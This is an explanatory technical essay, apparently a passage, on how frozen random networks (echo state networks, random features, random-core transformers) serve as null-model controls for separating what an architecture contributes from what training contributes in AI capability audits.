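# How much of a model's behaviour comes from its architecture and how much from training: random networks as a control in capability audits

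## Random cores, trained readouts and what a capability audit asks

A neural network's behaviour depends on its architecture, meaning how its parts are arranged and how signals pass between them, and on its training, which sets the numbers inside those parts. Researchers can separate their effects by leaving the inside of a network at its initial random values, training only a small part at its edge, and measuring what the resulting system can do. Such work on small networks became its own field in the early 2000s, and researchers have since extended it to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The results matter for AI audits because an auditor who finds that a model can do something dangerous may also need to know whether the ability came from training.

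### Weights, training and the parts of a transformer

A network multiplies incoming signals by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple nonlinear functions. Initialisation sets the weights' first values at random. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, followed common practice and drew most of theirs from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. Training then runs the network on examples, computes a loss (a number that grows with the error of the outputs), and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. A weight is frozen if training does not change it.

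A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first component, the input encoding, has one table with a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the vocabulary and another with a vector for each position in the text. The network adds each token's vector to the vector for its position, then passes the results through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

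Attention moves information between positions. If the matrix H has one row per position and d columns, attention computes

softmax( H W_Q (H W_K)ᵀ / √d ) H W_V

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are weight matrices. They turn each position's vector into a query, a key and a value. The product of one position's query with another's key is a score, softmax converts the scores into positive shares that add up to one, and each position receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward part) works on each position separately: it multiplies by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer comes the unembedding, a matrix that converts the final vector into one score per vocabulary token and so into probabilities for the next token.

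A random core is the attention and MLP layers with their weights fixed at their initial values. The readout is the final trained map from the core's internal state to the output, which in a transformer is the unembedding. The trained part is everything researchers train while the core stays fixed, and a result about a random core means little unless they specify what that includes.

### What a capability audit asks

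*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the audit of an advanced AI developer as rigorous third-party verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation measures the properties of systems and of the organisations that run them. In such an audit, the auditors have secure access to non-public information and examine the whole company, including its security practices and decision-making. A capability audit is narrower and establishes what a given model can do, especially where that could cause serious harm.

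*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three common methods. The first compares a new model's scores with those of an older model already judged safe. The second tests for a specific skill whose absence, experts believe, holds attackers back, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. The third, which is the most expensive, simulates a large part of an attack and measures how much more often novices succeed with the model than without it.

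All three can go wrong if the tester does not get the model to show what it can do. Elicitation means bringing out a capability that a model already has but does not show by default. The British government's AI Security Institute lists the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*: better prompts, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, and scaffolds that let the model work in stages. The Institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. Teaching uses further training to give a model a capability it lacked. Elicitation is easy to distinguish from teaching when the tester changes only the prompt, but much harder once the tester begins to adjust weights.

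These methods establish whether a capability is present, but not where it came from. To study its origin, researchers can use a random core as a null model, a comparison system that lacks the property under study. Suppose a trained model scores 90% on a test, and a copy with a random core scores 85% after researchers fit the same kind of trained part to it. Then most of the score is no evidence that training built anything inside the model. The learned computation is the part of the performance that the random core does not reach, here 5 percentage points. Interpretability researchers can use the same control when they test a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites a network's internal activity as a sparse combination of many directions, to which people or programs then attach descriptions. If a random network yields equally convincing descriptions, those descriptions are little evidence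 of what training did.

An auditor needs the exact architecture and initialisation scheme to build such a null model, but developers of closed models often keep these private. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals and training processes, which would include both.

### Reservoir computing

The random core is easiest to see in reservoir computing, which began with recurrent networks. A recurrent network's state at one moment feeds into its state at the next, which made training by gradient methods slow and sometimes unstable. Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, proposed leaving the internal connections untrained and training only the connections to the output. Maass, Natschläger and Markram (2002), in *Real-Time Computing Without Stable States*, reached the same idea independently from neuroscience,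 using simulated circuits of spiking neurons that they called liquid state machines. They compared the circuit to a pool into which someone drops pebbles, where the ripples at any moment carry information about the recent pebbles that an observer can learn to read.

Lukoševičius (2012) sets out the method as a recipe in *A Practical Guide to Applying Echo State Networks*. A slightly simplified version follows.

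1. Draw two matrices at random: W, which connects the N units of the reservoir to each other, and W_in, which feeds the input to them. Rescale W so that the influence of old inputs dies away. The usual gauge is the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of W, and a value below 1 is normally safe.
2. Run the input through the reservoir. With u(t) for the input and x(t) for the list of N unit activations, the update is x(t+1) = tanh(W x(t) + W_in u(t)), where tanh squashes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Nothing in this line ever changes.
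3. Discard the first states, which still depend on the arbitrary starting point, and collect the rest as the columns of a matrix X. Put the desired outputs in the columns of a matrix Y.
4. Fit the readout W_out, so that W_out X comes close to Y, by ridge regression:

W_out = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + β I)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and β is a small positive number that sets the penalty on large weights. A readout with very large weights amplifies tiny differences between states and fails as soon as conditions shift slightly. Fitting the readout takes a single calculation with one exact solution, whereas training a deep network requires a long search.

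In Jaeger's first example, the reservoir had 100 units, with 95% of the possible connections set to zero and the others set randomly to +0.4 or −0.4. The input was a sine wave, sin(t/5), and the target was half its seventh power. Jaeger ran the network for 300 steps, dropped the first 100 and fitted 100 output weights to the rest. The mean squared error on new data was about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Jaeger had not designed the reservoir to compute seventh powers, but its units distorted the sine wave in 100 different ways, and a weighted sum of the results gave the target. The task does suit this kind of network, because the seventh power of a sine is a sum of sine waves at one, three, five and seven times the original frequency, and a tanh network driven by a sine wave produces these odd multiples.

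Maass and colleagues specified more formally what each component must do. The circuit needs a separation property, so that different inputs lead to different internal states, and the readout needs an approximation property, so that it can turn those states into the required outputs. Under idealised conditions, a combination with both properties can approximate any computation whose dependence on the past fades with time. One circuit can also serve several readouts at once, each trained for a different task, so it is hard to say that the circuit is "for" any of them.

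A reservoir with N units can remember at most N independent values from its input, as Lukoševičius notes, and training the readout cannot raise that limit. Practitioners rarely use the first reservoir they draw. They tune the spectral radius, the scale of the inputs and the speed of the dynamics, judging each setting by training a readout and measuring its error. The individual weights are random, but choosing these global settings for the task is a small amount of training, which anyone using a random network as a control should take into account.

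### Random features

Random features apply the same split between a random core and a trained readout to data without a time dimension. The idea comes from kernel methods, which make predictions by using a kernel k(x, y) to measure how similar a new example is to each stored training example. The most familiar kernel is the Gaussian, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), which equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With n training examples, these methods must store n² comparisons, which becomes impractical for large datasets.

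Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, replaced the comparisons with a fixed random map. It converts each input x into D numbers, and the number in place j is

z_j(x) = √(2/D) cos(w_j · x + b_j)

The kernel determines the probability distribution of the random vector w_j (for the Gaussian kernel, a bell curve in every dimension), and b_j is a random angle between 0 and 2π. Multiplying z(x) and z(y) entry by entry and adding the results gives their inner product, which approximates k(x, y).

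The reason is an identity from school trigonometry: twice the product of cos(w·x + b) and cos(w·y + b) equals cos(w·(x − y)) plus cos(w·(x + y) + 2b). The second term averages to zero over all angles b. The first depends only on the difference between x and y, and its average over w is exactly the kernel if w is drawn from a suitable distribution, which Bochner's theorem guarantees exists. With D random draws, the inner product is a sample average, so it approaches the true value as D grows. Rahimi and Recht also gave a version with pairs of sines and cosines, which *On the Error of Random Fourier Features* (2015) found to be more accurate for the Gaussian kernel.

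The remaining step is ridge regression on z(x), the same fit as in a reservoir. On census data, Rahimi and Recht got 5% error in 36 seconds with 500 random features, while an exact kernel machine took 13 minutes and got 9%. The method did worse on a forest-cover dataset where memorising many local exceptions helps. Even with 5,000 features of this kind, it misclassified 11.6% of cases, compared with 2.2% for the exact machine.

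Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Random Features for Kernel Approximation*, point out that a random feature model is a two-layer neural network with a frozen random first layer and a trained second layer. Seen this way, a reservoir is a random feature map with memory, and a transformer with a random core and a trained unembedding is similar to both but has more layers.

### A worked example: XOR

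The smallest case in which a frozen unit makes a difference has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear formula a + b·x1 + c·x2 can compute it, because the formula's outputs at (0,0) and (1,1) always have the same sum as its outputs at (1,0) and (0,1), while for XOR the two sums are 0 and 2. The least-squares linear fit outputs 0.5 for every input.

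Now add one fixed unit, with numbers chosen without any regard to XOR:

h = max(0, 0.7·x1 + 0.9·x2 − 0.5)

and fit a linear readout on x1, x2 and h. The fit gives the output 1.8·x1 + 2.6·x2 − 4h.

| x1 | x2 | 0.7·x1 + 0.9·x2 − 0.5 | h | 1.8·x1 + 2.6·x2 | −4h | Output | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.6 | −1.6 | 1 | 1 |
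| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4.4 | −4.4 | 0 | 0 |

The output is exact in all four cases. Which part did the computation?

There is a good argument for crediting the fixed unit h. The readout is linear, and no linear formula in x1 and x2 computes XOR, so the necessary nonlinearity must have come from h. The values of h at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to 1.1, and those at (0,1) and (1,0) add up to 0.6. The difference of 0.5 measures the nonlinearity, since it would be zero for a linear function. XOR needs a difference of −2, so the readout's weight on h is −2 / 0.5 = −4.

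But there is an equally good argument for the readout. If we keep the same unit but change the readout to −0.4·x1 − 0.8·x2 + 2h, the output is AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If the readout can also add a constant, we can produce any of the sixteen possible functions of two bits by choosing its four numbers. The unit therefore supplies a nonlinearity that isn't specific to XOR, and the readout determines which function is computed.

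The result also depends on chance. If the constant in the unit had been −2 instead of −0.5, h would have been 0 in every case and useless. If it had been +0.5, the unit would never have reached its flat part, and h would have been just another linear formula. A single random unit may well fail in one of these ways, but among a thousand, some will almost certainly bend in a useful place. Lukoševičius describes the same effect in reservoirs, where classes that no linear rule can separate in the original data often become separable in the larger space of reservoir states. His advice to average over several random draws also applies when the random network is a control.

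### Three meanings of capacity

Writers on this subject use the word "capacity" for three different quantities, and arguments about random networks often slide from one to another.

Expressivity is what an architecture could compute under some setting of all its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Most mathematical theorems about neural networks concern expressivity. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, remark that earlier theorems on what prompts can make a transformer do rely on particular weights that training is not guaranteed to reach or even approach.

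Architectural capacity is what the architecture can do when its core is random and researchers train only a specified part. Researchers measure it by experiment, and it depends on the width of the core, the distribution of the random weights and the trained part. The XOR network shows how it differs from expressivity. The architecture is the same whether the unit's constant is −0.5 or −2, so the expressivity is the same and includes XOR. But when the constant is frozen at −2, no readout can produce XOR.

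Storage is the amount of information, in bits, that training has written into the weights. One way to measure it is to train a network on arbitrary associations and count how many it retains. Zhong and Andreas used random numbers from 1 to 512 as answers, so each remembered answer accounts for 9 bits. In the XOR example, a readout that can pick out any one of sixteen functions stores 4 bits. With the dead unit, it can produce only six of them exactly (the two constants, each input, and each input reversed), so it stores about 2.6 bits. How much the trained part can usefully store therefore depends on the frozen part.

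### What researchers may train around a random core

A readout is one of several options. Two others need a brief explanation because people use them every day to adapt fully trained models.

A soft prompt is a series of trained vectors placed in front of the input. Unlike the vectors of an ordinary prompt, which must come from the embedding table because the prompt consists of tokens, these can take any values and need not correspond to any text. Prefix-tuning, a variant, inserts trained vectors into the keys and values of every attention layer.

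A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter pairs a frozen d × d weight matrix W with two thin matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × d). The network uses W + BA in place of W, and training changes only A and B. With a rank r of 8 and a width d of 1,024, training adjusts 16,384 numbers while more than a million stay frozen. If r rises to d, BA can equal any d × d matrix, so the frozen W no longer limits what W + BA can be.

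The sizes are easiest to compare in a hypothetical transformer with 24 layers, a width of 1,024, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a context length of 1,024 tokens and MLPs with the usual hidden width of four times the model's width.

| Trained part | Trained numbers |
|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | about 20,000 |
| LoRA adapters of rank 8 on two attention matrices per layer | about 790,000 |
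| Readout (unembedding) | about 51 million |
| Input encoding | about 52 million |
| Input encoding and readout | about 103 million |
| Everything, core included | about 405 million |

This order can change with the task. With a vocabulary of four symbols, this model's readout would shrink to about 4,000 numbers, fewer than the soft prompt has. A trained part's usefulness depends on where it acts, not just on its size. A soft prompt and an input encoding act before the core and can steer what it computes, whereas a readout can only use the core's output.

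Researchers draw three conclusions from experiments with random, untrained parts. The first is that untrained architectures already contain useful computation, which the trained part only has to reach. Zhong and Andreas interpret their success with random transformers on arithmetic and recall tasks this way. The second is that training creates the computation that matters, while random cores supply generic material that falls short on harder tasks. For example, in *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model*, Köster and Uchida (2025) trained networks to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter and measured a loss of 2.01 for a reservoir, against 1.67 for a transformer with about as many trained weights. The third is that the division between architecture and training depends on what researchers choose to train. This view gains support from Hsu and Lai's proof that a suitable soft prompt alone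 can make a random attention layer approximate any function in a broad class.

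## The view that untrained architectures already contain useful computation

Researchers who hold this view note that a random network already processes its input. Its layers combine signals from different places and pass them through nonlinear functions, and a wide network does this in thousands of different ways. If one of those ways, or a weighted sum of several, suits a task, training only has to find it. The early support came from theorems about random features and reservoirs, followed by experiments on images. The main evidence now comes from transformers whose inner layers keep their random weights.

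### A guarantee for random features

The random features of 2007 approximate a kernel, but a good approximation to a kernel does not by itself guarantee good predictions. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, supplied a guarantee for the predictions. Their predictor is a weighted sum of K random units:

f(x) = α₁ φ(x; w₁) + … + α_K φ(x; w_K)

The function φ can be almost anything whose values stay between −1 and 1, such as a cosine or a yes-or-no test on one input variable. The researcher draws the settings w₁ to w_K from a distribution p without looking at the data, then fits only the weights α to m labelled examples.

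Rahimi and Recht compare this predictor with the best function that an infinite supply of such units could produce, subject to one condition:

f(x) = ∫ α(w) φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w) for every w

The condition excludes functions that put heavy weight on units that p rarely draws. The theorem also requires that the examples be independent draws from one distribution and that the loss change at most L times as fast as the prediction. Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the predictor's expected loss on new data exceeds the best in the class by at most a constant times

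(1/√m + 1/√K) · L · C · √log(1/δ)

The term in K comes from approximating the best function in the class with an average of K random units. Each unit gets the weight α(w_k)/p(w_k), which the condition keeps between −C and C. The expected value of this average is exactly the best function, and because the terms are independent and bounded, the error is roughly C/√K. A good readout therefore exists for nearly every random draw, and ordinary convex optimisation can find one.

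The guarantee depends on the fit between the task and the random units only through the constant C. If C is ten times larger, the same guarantee requires a hundred times as many units. Nobody knows C in advance for a real task, and Rahimi and Recht accept that experiments are the most reliable way to show that the class of functions is rich enough. On three classification problems, they compared random units with AdaBoost, a method that selects each unit to suit the data. The random version needed more units, but it was almost as accurate and reached a given error rate ten to a thousand times faster.

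### From existence to random draws in echo state networks

A decade later, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2018) proved the corresponding theorem for Jaeger's reservoirs in *Echo state networks are universal*. It covers rules that turn a history of bounded inputs into an output, use only past and present inputs, and stay the same over time. The rules must also have fading memory, meaning that two histories that are close in the recent past give close outputs, however much they differed long ago. For every such rule and every tolerance, some echo state network with a linear readout stays within that tolerance of the rule's output at all times.

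In their proof, Grigoryeva and Ortega build a reservoir for each target rule rather than drawing one at random, although the title suggests that random reservoirs can do anything of this kind. They first approximate the target rule by a system of polynomial equations, then approximate that system by an ordinary neural network, and finally assemble the reservoir's connection matrix from that network's weights. The theorem therefore concerns expressivity, not architectural capacity. They note that it does not fully explain why randomly drawn reservoirs work.

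Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega (2020), in *Approximation Bounds for Random Neural Networks and Reservoir Systems*, filled much of this gap. They draw the internal weights from a distribution that does not depend on the target, train the readout, adjust three global settings, and prove a bound on the error. They also address a weakness in the 2008 theorem, that one often cannot tell whether a given function belongs to the class it covers. They show that sufficiently smooth functions do belong, even when the weights come from a uniform distribution.

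For a function of q variables, "sufficiently smooth" means roughly that its derivatives up to order q + 3 exist and are square-integrable, so a function of ten variables needs derivatives up to order 13. A function defined on discrete symbols, such as the tokens a transformer takes as input, always has some smooth extension. But if similar inputs have unrelated answers, the extension must bend sharply and the constants in the bound become very large.

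A random reservoir also needs suitable global settings. In *Driven criticality links universal computation and optimal representations* (2026), reservoirs with weak internal connections retain information about past inputs only briefly, and the thresholds between regimes vary with the random draw. The paper's universality result uses polynomial readouts, which multiply unit activations together and so perform some of the nonlinear computation themselves.

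### Random filters and pruned networks

Image researchers found the effect in practice. In *What Is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* (2009), Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues passed photographs through one layer of random filters and trained a linear classifier on their output. The classifier recognised 53% of the objects in Caltech101, a collection with about a hundred categories. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2%.

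In *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Saxe, Koh and colleagues (2011) explained why a convolutional network with random weights can compute useful features. Such a network slides a small filter across the whole image and then pools the responses, in their version by squaring those from neighbouring positions and adding them up. They proved that, for any filter, including a random one, a pooled unit responds most strongly to a wave pattern at the filter's dominant frequency, wherever the pattern is in the image. The exact proof assumes that the filter wraps around the image's edges, but a second theorem shows that this makes little difference. The architecture alone therefore lets the unit detect a particular frequency regardless of position, which is useful for recognising objects.

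On greyscale versions of the small images in CIFAR-10, a linear classifier on raw pixels scored 28.2%, the best random network 53.2% and the best trained network 59.5%. Random filters in a good architecture gave four fifths of the best trained network's improvement over raw pixels. Some trained networks did worse than random networks with better-chosen filter and pooling sizes. Saxe and colleagues proposed that researchers routinely report random-weight performance, to separate what an architecture contributes from what learning contributes. An auditor would use random-weight performance as the null model. In *Decoding Projections From Frozen Random Weights in Autoencoders*, Thomas, Ramani and colleagues make the same proposal after showing that a decoder can recover the broad structure of images from a frozen random encoder.

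A stronger-sounding result came from pruning, the removal of connections from a network. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) left every weight at its random value and learned only which connections to keep. Their algorithm scores each connection and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer. It raises a connection's score when the signal through it would push the next unit in the direction that lowers the loss. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of photographs, they pruned a random Wide ResNet-50 to 20.6 million connections and reached 73.3% accuracy. A fully trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights reaches the same accuracy, and a fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

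Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by counting. A given subnetwork has only a tiny probability q of being close to a good trained network, but the probability that none of S subnetworks is close is about (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero because S grows so fast with width. Similarly, a long enough string of random letters contains any given sentence, but the reader still needs to know where to look. By the standard counting formula, choosing which 30% of 69 million connections to keep can supply up to about 61 million bits. When the network keeps nearly all its connections, its outputs are no better than random. Pruning therefore shows that good solutions exist inside a large random network, but the training that finds them may supply as much information as ordinary training would.

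### Transformers with random cores

Zhong and Andreas's experiments support this view most strongly, because the part they trained was small compared with the random core and could not change anything inside it. They built two-layer transformers with a width of 1,024, trained the input encoding and the readout, and left the core at its random initial weights, which is a stricter condition than freezing attention alone. The core had about 25.2 million weights, and the trained part had between 90,000 and 627,000, depending on the task's vocabulary and sequence length.

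They set four tasks:

- In modular addition, the model receives two numbers from 0 to 198 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 199. It trains on 95% of all pairs, and the test uses the rest.
- In retrieval, it reads up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then a query for one of the markers, and must return the corresponding value.
- In decimal addition, it adds two ten-digit numbers, written with the last digit first.
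- In bracket balancing, it decides whether a string of up to 60 brackets closes properly.

The scores below are median test accuracies over ten random restarts. The LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network, fully trained for comparison.

| Task | Random core, width 1,024 | Random core, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 | LSTM, width 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
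| Modular addition | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Retrieval | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% | 99.5% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% | 53.0% |
| Bracket balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

At width 1,024, the fully trained model does no better than the random-core model on any task, and it does worse on brackets, which Zhong and Andreas attribute to imperfect training settings. The random-core models also resemble trained ones internally. In the retrieval task, one attention head links each value to its marker and a head in the next layer links the query to the right value, much like the "induction heads" that researchers had found in trained language models. In modular addition, the learned token vectors arrange the numbers in circles, as they do in fully trained models.

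The bracket task is the weakest of the four tests, since even the width-16 random core scores 87.3% on it. A transformer that replaces attention with a plain running sum scores 97.3% on brackets, but only 17.7% on retrieval and 26.4% on decimal addition. Those two tasks need attention, though random attention was enough for both.

Zhong and Andreas conclude too much from their comparison with an LSTM. They say that suitable embeddings give access to these circuits in random transformers but not in LSTMs. But they trained the whole LSTM, and the matching control would be an LSTM with a random core and trained embeddings. The trained LSTM's 53% accuracy on decimal addition may show only that LSTMs are hard to train on that task.

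### What happens when only the readout is trained

Zhong and Andreas also tried training the readout alone, as in a reservoir, along with two other restrictions, again at width 1,024.

| Task | Readout only | Input encoding only | Token vectors and readout, positions frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition, training pairs | 47.9% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Modular addition, unseen pairs | 0.4% | 1.2% | 100% |
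| Retrieval | 17.7% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Decimal addition | 27.3% | 100% | 48.5% |
| Bracket balancing | 92.3% | 100% | 100% |

In the classical reservoir setting, the random transformer fails. Its 0.4% accuracy on unseen modular addition pairs is no better than guessing, which would be right one time in 199, or 0.5%. The readout learned almost half of the training pairs, about 18,000, but nothing that carried over to new ones. On retrieval, the random transformer scores 17.7%, little better than the roughly 13% a model would get by naming one of the values in the list. On decimal addition, it scores about the same as the transformer without real attention.

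This is consistent with the theorems on random features, but it shows how much their conditions matter. An untrained input encoding gives every token an arbitrary vector, so the vector for 17 is no closer to the vector for 18 than to the one for 150. The target is therefore a very irregular function of the vectors the core receives. Rahimi and Recht's constant C would probably be huge, and a useful guarantee would probably need far more than 1,024 units.

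Training only the input encoding, with a random readout, gives perfect scores on every task except modular addition, so most of the success depends on how the inputs enter the core. An auditor whose control trained only the readout would count 82 of the 100 percentage points on retrieval as learned computation. If the control included a trained input encoding, the auditor would count none, even though the architecture and the random core weights are the same.

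### Subspace selection

Zhong and Andreas explain their results by what they call subspace selection. The state at each position is a vector with 1,024 dimensions. By adjusting the token vectors, training can confine these states largely to a few directions, along which the random layers perform a small, fixed computation. A wide core has an enormous number of such directions and combinations of them, and training searches for a set that produces the required computation.

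The retrieval task shows how this could work. Attention compares a query vector u with a marker vector v through the score u M vᵀ, where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ is random and frozen. The query has to score high with one marker and low with the 29 others. If we ignore the split into separate heads and the rest of the network, this gives 30 linear equations for the entries of u. At width 1,024 there are 1,024 unknowns, so almost any random M allows a solution. At width 16 there are too few unknowns, which is also a plausible reason why full training reaches only 12.0% there.

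To test the explanation, Zhong and Andreas measured how much of the variation in the internal states lies along the ten most important directions. In modular addition with a random core, the share was 72.9% at the input, 63.6% after the first layer and 44.7% after the second. The ten most variable individual neurons accounted for only about 3% at each stage. The computation thus occupies few dimensions but spreads across many neurons, which distinguishes it from the pruned networks of Ramanujan and colleagues. Zhong and Andreas also show by construction that two-layer transformers can solve all four tasks in a small number of dimensions that does not grow with the network's width, with six being enough for modular addition.

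These measurements give only partial support, because fully trained models often use few dimensions too. In retrieval, the ten main directions account for 83.5% of the variation after the first layer of the fully trained model, but only 30.0% in the model with a random core.

The circuit-imitation test is more direct, since it controls how many dimensions a task needs. Zhong and Andreas generated small random transformers as targets, with three layers, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and widths from 4 to 128. They enlarged the targets' random weights so the outputs would depend strongly on the input. Then they trained only the input encoding and readout of another random transformer to reproduce the target's output probabilities on random sequences of 40 tokens. They measured the remaining error as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree. The error rose sharply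 as the target's width went from 12 to 16 to 32. Even a random core of width 512 could match only targets much narrower or shallower than itself, and fully trained models did considerably better. Zhong and Andreas suggest that random transformers may be able to learn only computations that fit into a low-dimensional subspace.

That gives a rough idea of when a random core will be hard to beat as a control. It will do well when the intermediate results at each position can be reduced to a few numbers, and badly when the model must track many independent quantities at once.

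### Memorisation and simple stories

Random cores do poorly on two tasks in the same paper. In the memorisation task, Zhong and Andreas trained two-layer transformers of width 128 to recall a random 9-bit answer for each of 262,144 two-number keys.

| Model | Associations recalled | Bits stored | Trained weights | Bits per trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 80.54% | 1,900,177 | 659,584 | 2.88 |
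| Random core | 4.53% | 106,876 | 262,784 | 0.41 |

The random-core model has fewer trained weights, which explains only part of the gap, since each trained weight also stores one seventh as much. Arbitrary facts have no common structure that a few well-chosen directions could capture.

Language needs both kinds of ability, since a model must follow general patterns and also know many particular facts about words. Zhong and Andreas trained models on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A random core of width 512, with about 10 million trained weights around it, reached a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. A loss of 2.64 corresponds to the average uncertainty of choosing among about 14 equally likely next tokens, and a loss of 1.35 to choosing among about 4. A fully trained model of width 32, with only 0.7 million weights, did about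 as well as the random-core model. Random cores with two layers had a lower loss than those with four.

The stories are better than one might expect from these numbers. Given an opening about a boy who builds a tower of blocks, the random-core model kept the boy, his name and his tower in the story, and most of its sentences were grammatical. It also wrote "Max put him back on the floor", where "him" refers to nobody. Zhong and Andreas describe the output as grammatical but largely nonsensical. They caution that their experiments cover a small part of the possible transformer designs and that the trends may change as models grow.

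### Whether "already implemented" follows

Zhong and Andreas conclude from the four algorithmic tasks that "some algorithmic capabilities are present in transformers" before any training, and that suitable inputs make them accessible. They argue that training with a frozen core can only produce functions that the random model has "already implemented", in the words of their abstract, "up to a choice of encoding scheme". The finished system computes U(F(E(x))), where E is the input encoding, F the random core and U the readout. Training found an E and a U that make this equal to the desired function. Since F never changed, the same E and U would have worked from the start.

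This is true of every function that such a system fits. In the memorisation test, the model with the random core learned about 11,900 associations between random numbers. By the same definition, its core had already implemented those associations up to a choice of encoding, although Zhong and Andreas drew the core at random, without reference to the associations. They place this knowledge in the embeddings. So the definition does not distinguish computation that the core performs from computation that the encoding supplies.

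Someone can multiply two numbers with an adding machine by looking up their logarithms in a table, adding these on the machine and converting the total back with a second table. The machine then implements multiplication "up to a choice of encoding". It is essential, because neither table can combine two numbers, but it only adds, and the fact that turns addition into multiplication is in the tables. The stronger the encoding, the harder it is to decide how much of the computation to attribute to the system itself, which is why Hsu and Lai's result on prompting random transformers can be read in such different ways.

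Zhong and Andreas have a good answer to part of this objection. A transformer's trained tables are as limited as the logarithm tables. The input encoding assigns each token a vector independently of the other tokens, and the readout uses only the final state at one position. Neither can compare a query with a marker that appeared dozens of tokens earlier, so the core must do it. The tables are also too small to store the answers. The bracket task has about 90,000 trained weights, while there are more than 10¹⁸ strings of 60 brackets, and the model is right on strings that were not in its training data. A random core therefore carries out real computation on the sequence that did not come from training.

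It is less clear that this computation is itself addition or retrieval. In modular addition, the trained token vectors place the numbers on circles, which makes the arithmetic wrap around at 199. With arbitrary vectors and a trained readout, accuracy on new pairs is at chance. The core has to combine two vectors and provide enough nonlinearity for a readout to use, much as the fixed unit in the XOR example provided a bend that could serve many functions. Cores drawn from the same distribution also succeeded at all four tasks, which suggests that they contribute general-purpose operations rather than four separate algorithms.

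Zhong and Andreas did not try moving the learned input encoding to a newly drawn random core and retraining only the readout, an experiment that could help settle the matter. If accuracy stayed near 100%, the task-specific structure would lie mostly in the encoding, and almost any core would work. If accuracy fell to chance, the encoding must have been fitted to the peculiarities of its original core, which would greatly strengthen the claim that training selects a computation already present in that core.

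## The view that training creates the computation that matters

Holders of this view accept that a random core computes something, but they think the computation is generic, so a hard task needs either an impossibly large core or training that adapts the core to the task. They support this mathematically with limits on systems where researchers train only the readout, and experimentally by replacing a pretrained core with a random one while keeping the trained part the same.

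### A ceiling on what a readout can extract

The limit on how much a reservoir of N units can remember is part of a broader limit on everything that a linear readout can compute from those units. This broader limit rests on a measure called information processing capacity. The researcher feeds the network independent random inputs, chooses some function z of the recent inputs as the target, and fits the best linear readout. The capacity for z, as *Deriving task specific performance from the information processing capacity* defines it, is

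C[z] = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean of z²)

The measurement ranges from 0 for a useless reproduction of z to 1 for a perfect one. The researcher then repeats it for many orthogonal targets, where the product of any two averages to zero. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, *Memory–Non-Linearity Trade-Off in Distance-Based Delay Networks* uses products of Legendre polynomials applied to inputs at different delays.

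The capacities for all these targets add up to at most N, the number of linearly independent state variables. *Embedding Bifurcations into Pneumatic Artificial Muscle*, which applies the measure to a physical reservoir, notes that the total equals N if the network has the echo state property, meaning that its state eventually stops depending on its starting point.

The capacities of a set of perpendicular targets cannot add up to more than N, because the functions that a readout can produce form an N-dimensional space. If a target z is scaled to length 1, C[z] is the squared length of its projection onto that space. This equals the sum of the squared components of z along N perpendicular unit vectors, e₁ to e_N, in the space. When the capacities of all the targets are added up, each e_j contributes the sum of its squared components along the targets. That sum is at most 1 because the targets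 are perpendicular and e_j has length 1, so the N vectors together contribute at most N.

Because a reservoir's total capacity is fixed, using more of it for nonlinear computation leaves less for memory. A linear reservoir of 50 units can use its whole capacity to recall past inputs, but it cannot multiply two of them. Larger inputs push tanh units into their curved range, which gives the reservoir more capacity for powers and products and less for recall. There are 285 products of Legendre polynomials with total degree at most 3 on the last ten inputs, so a 50-unit reservoir's average capacity for them is at most 50/285, or about 0.18.

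The same geometry helps explain why a trained readout alone failed at modular addition in Zhong and Andreas's experiments. That task has 199 × 199 = 39,601 possible inputs, and the readout received 1,024 state variables. If those variables had no particular relation to the task, they would capture on average about 2.6% of the variation in each answer.

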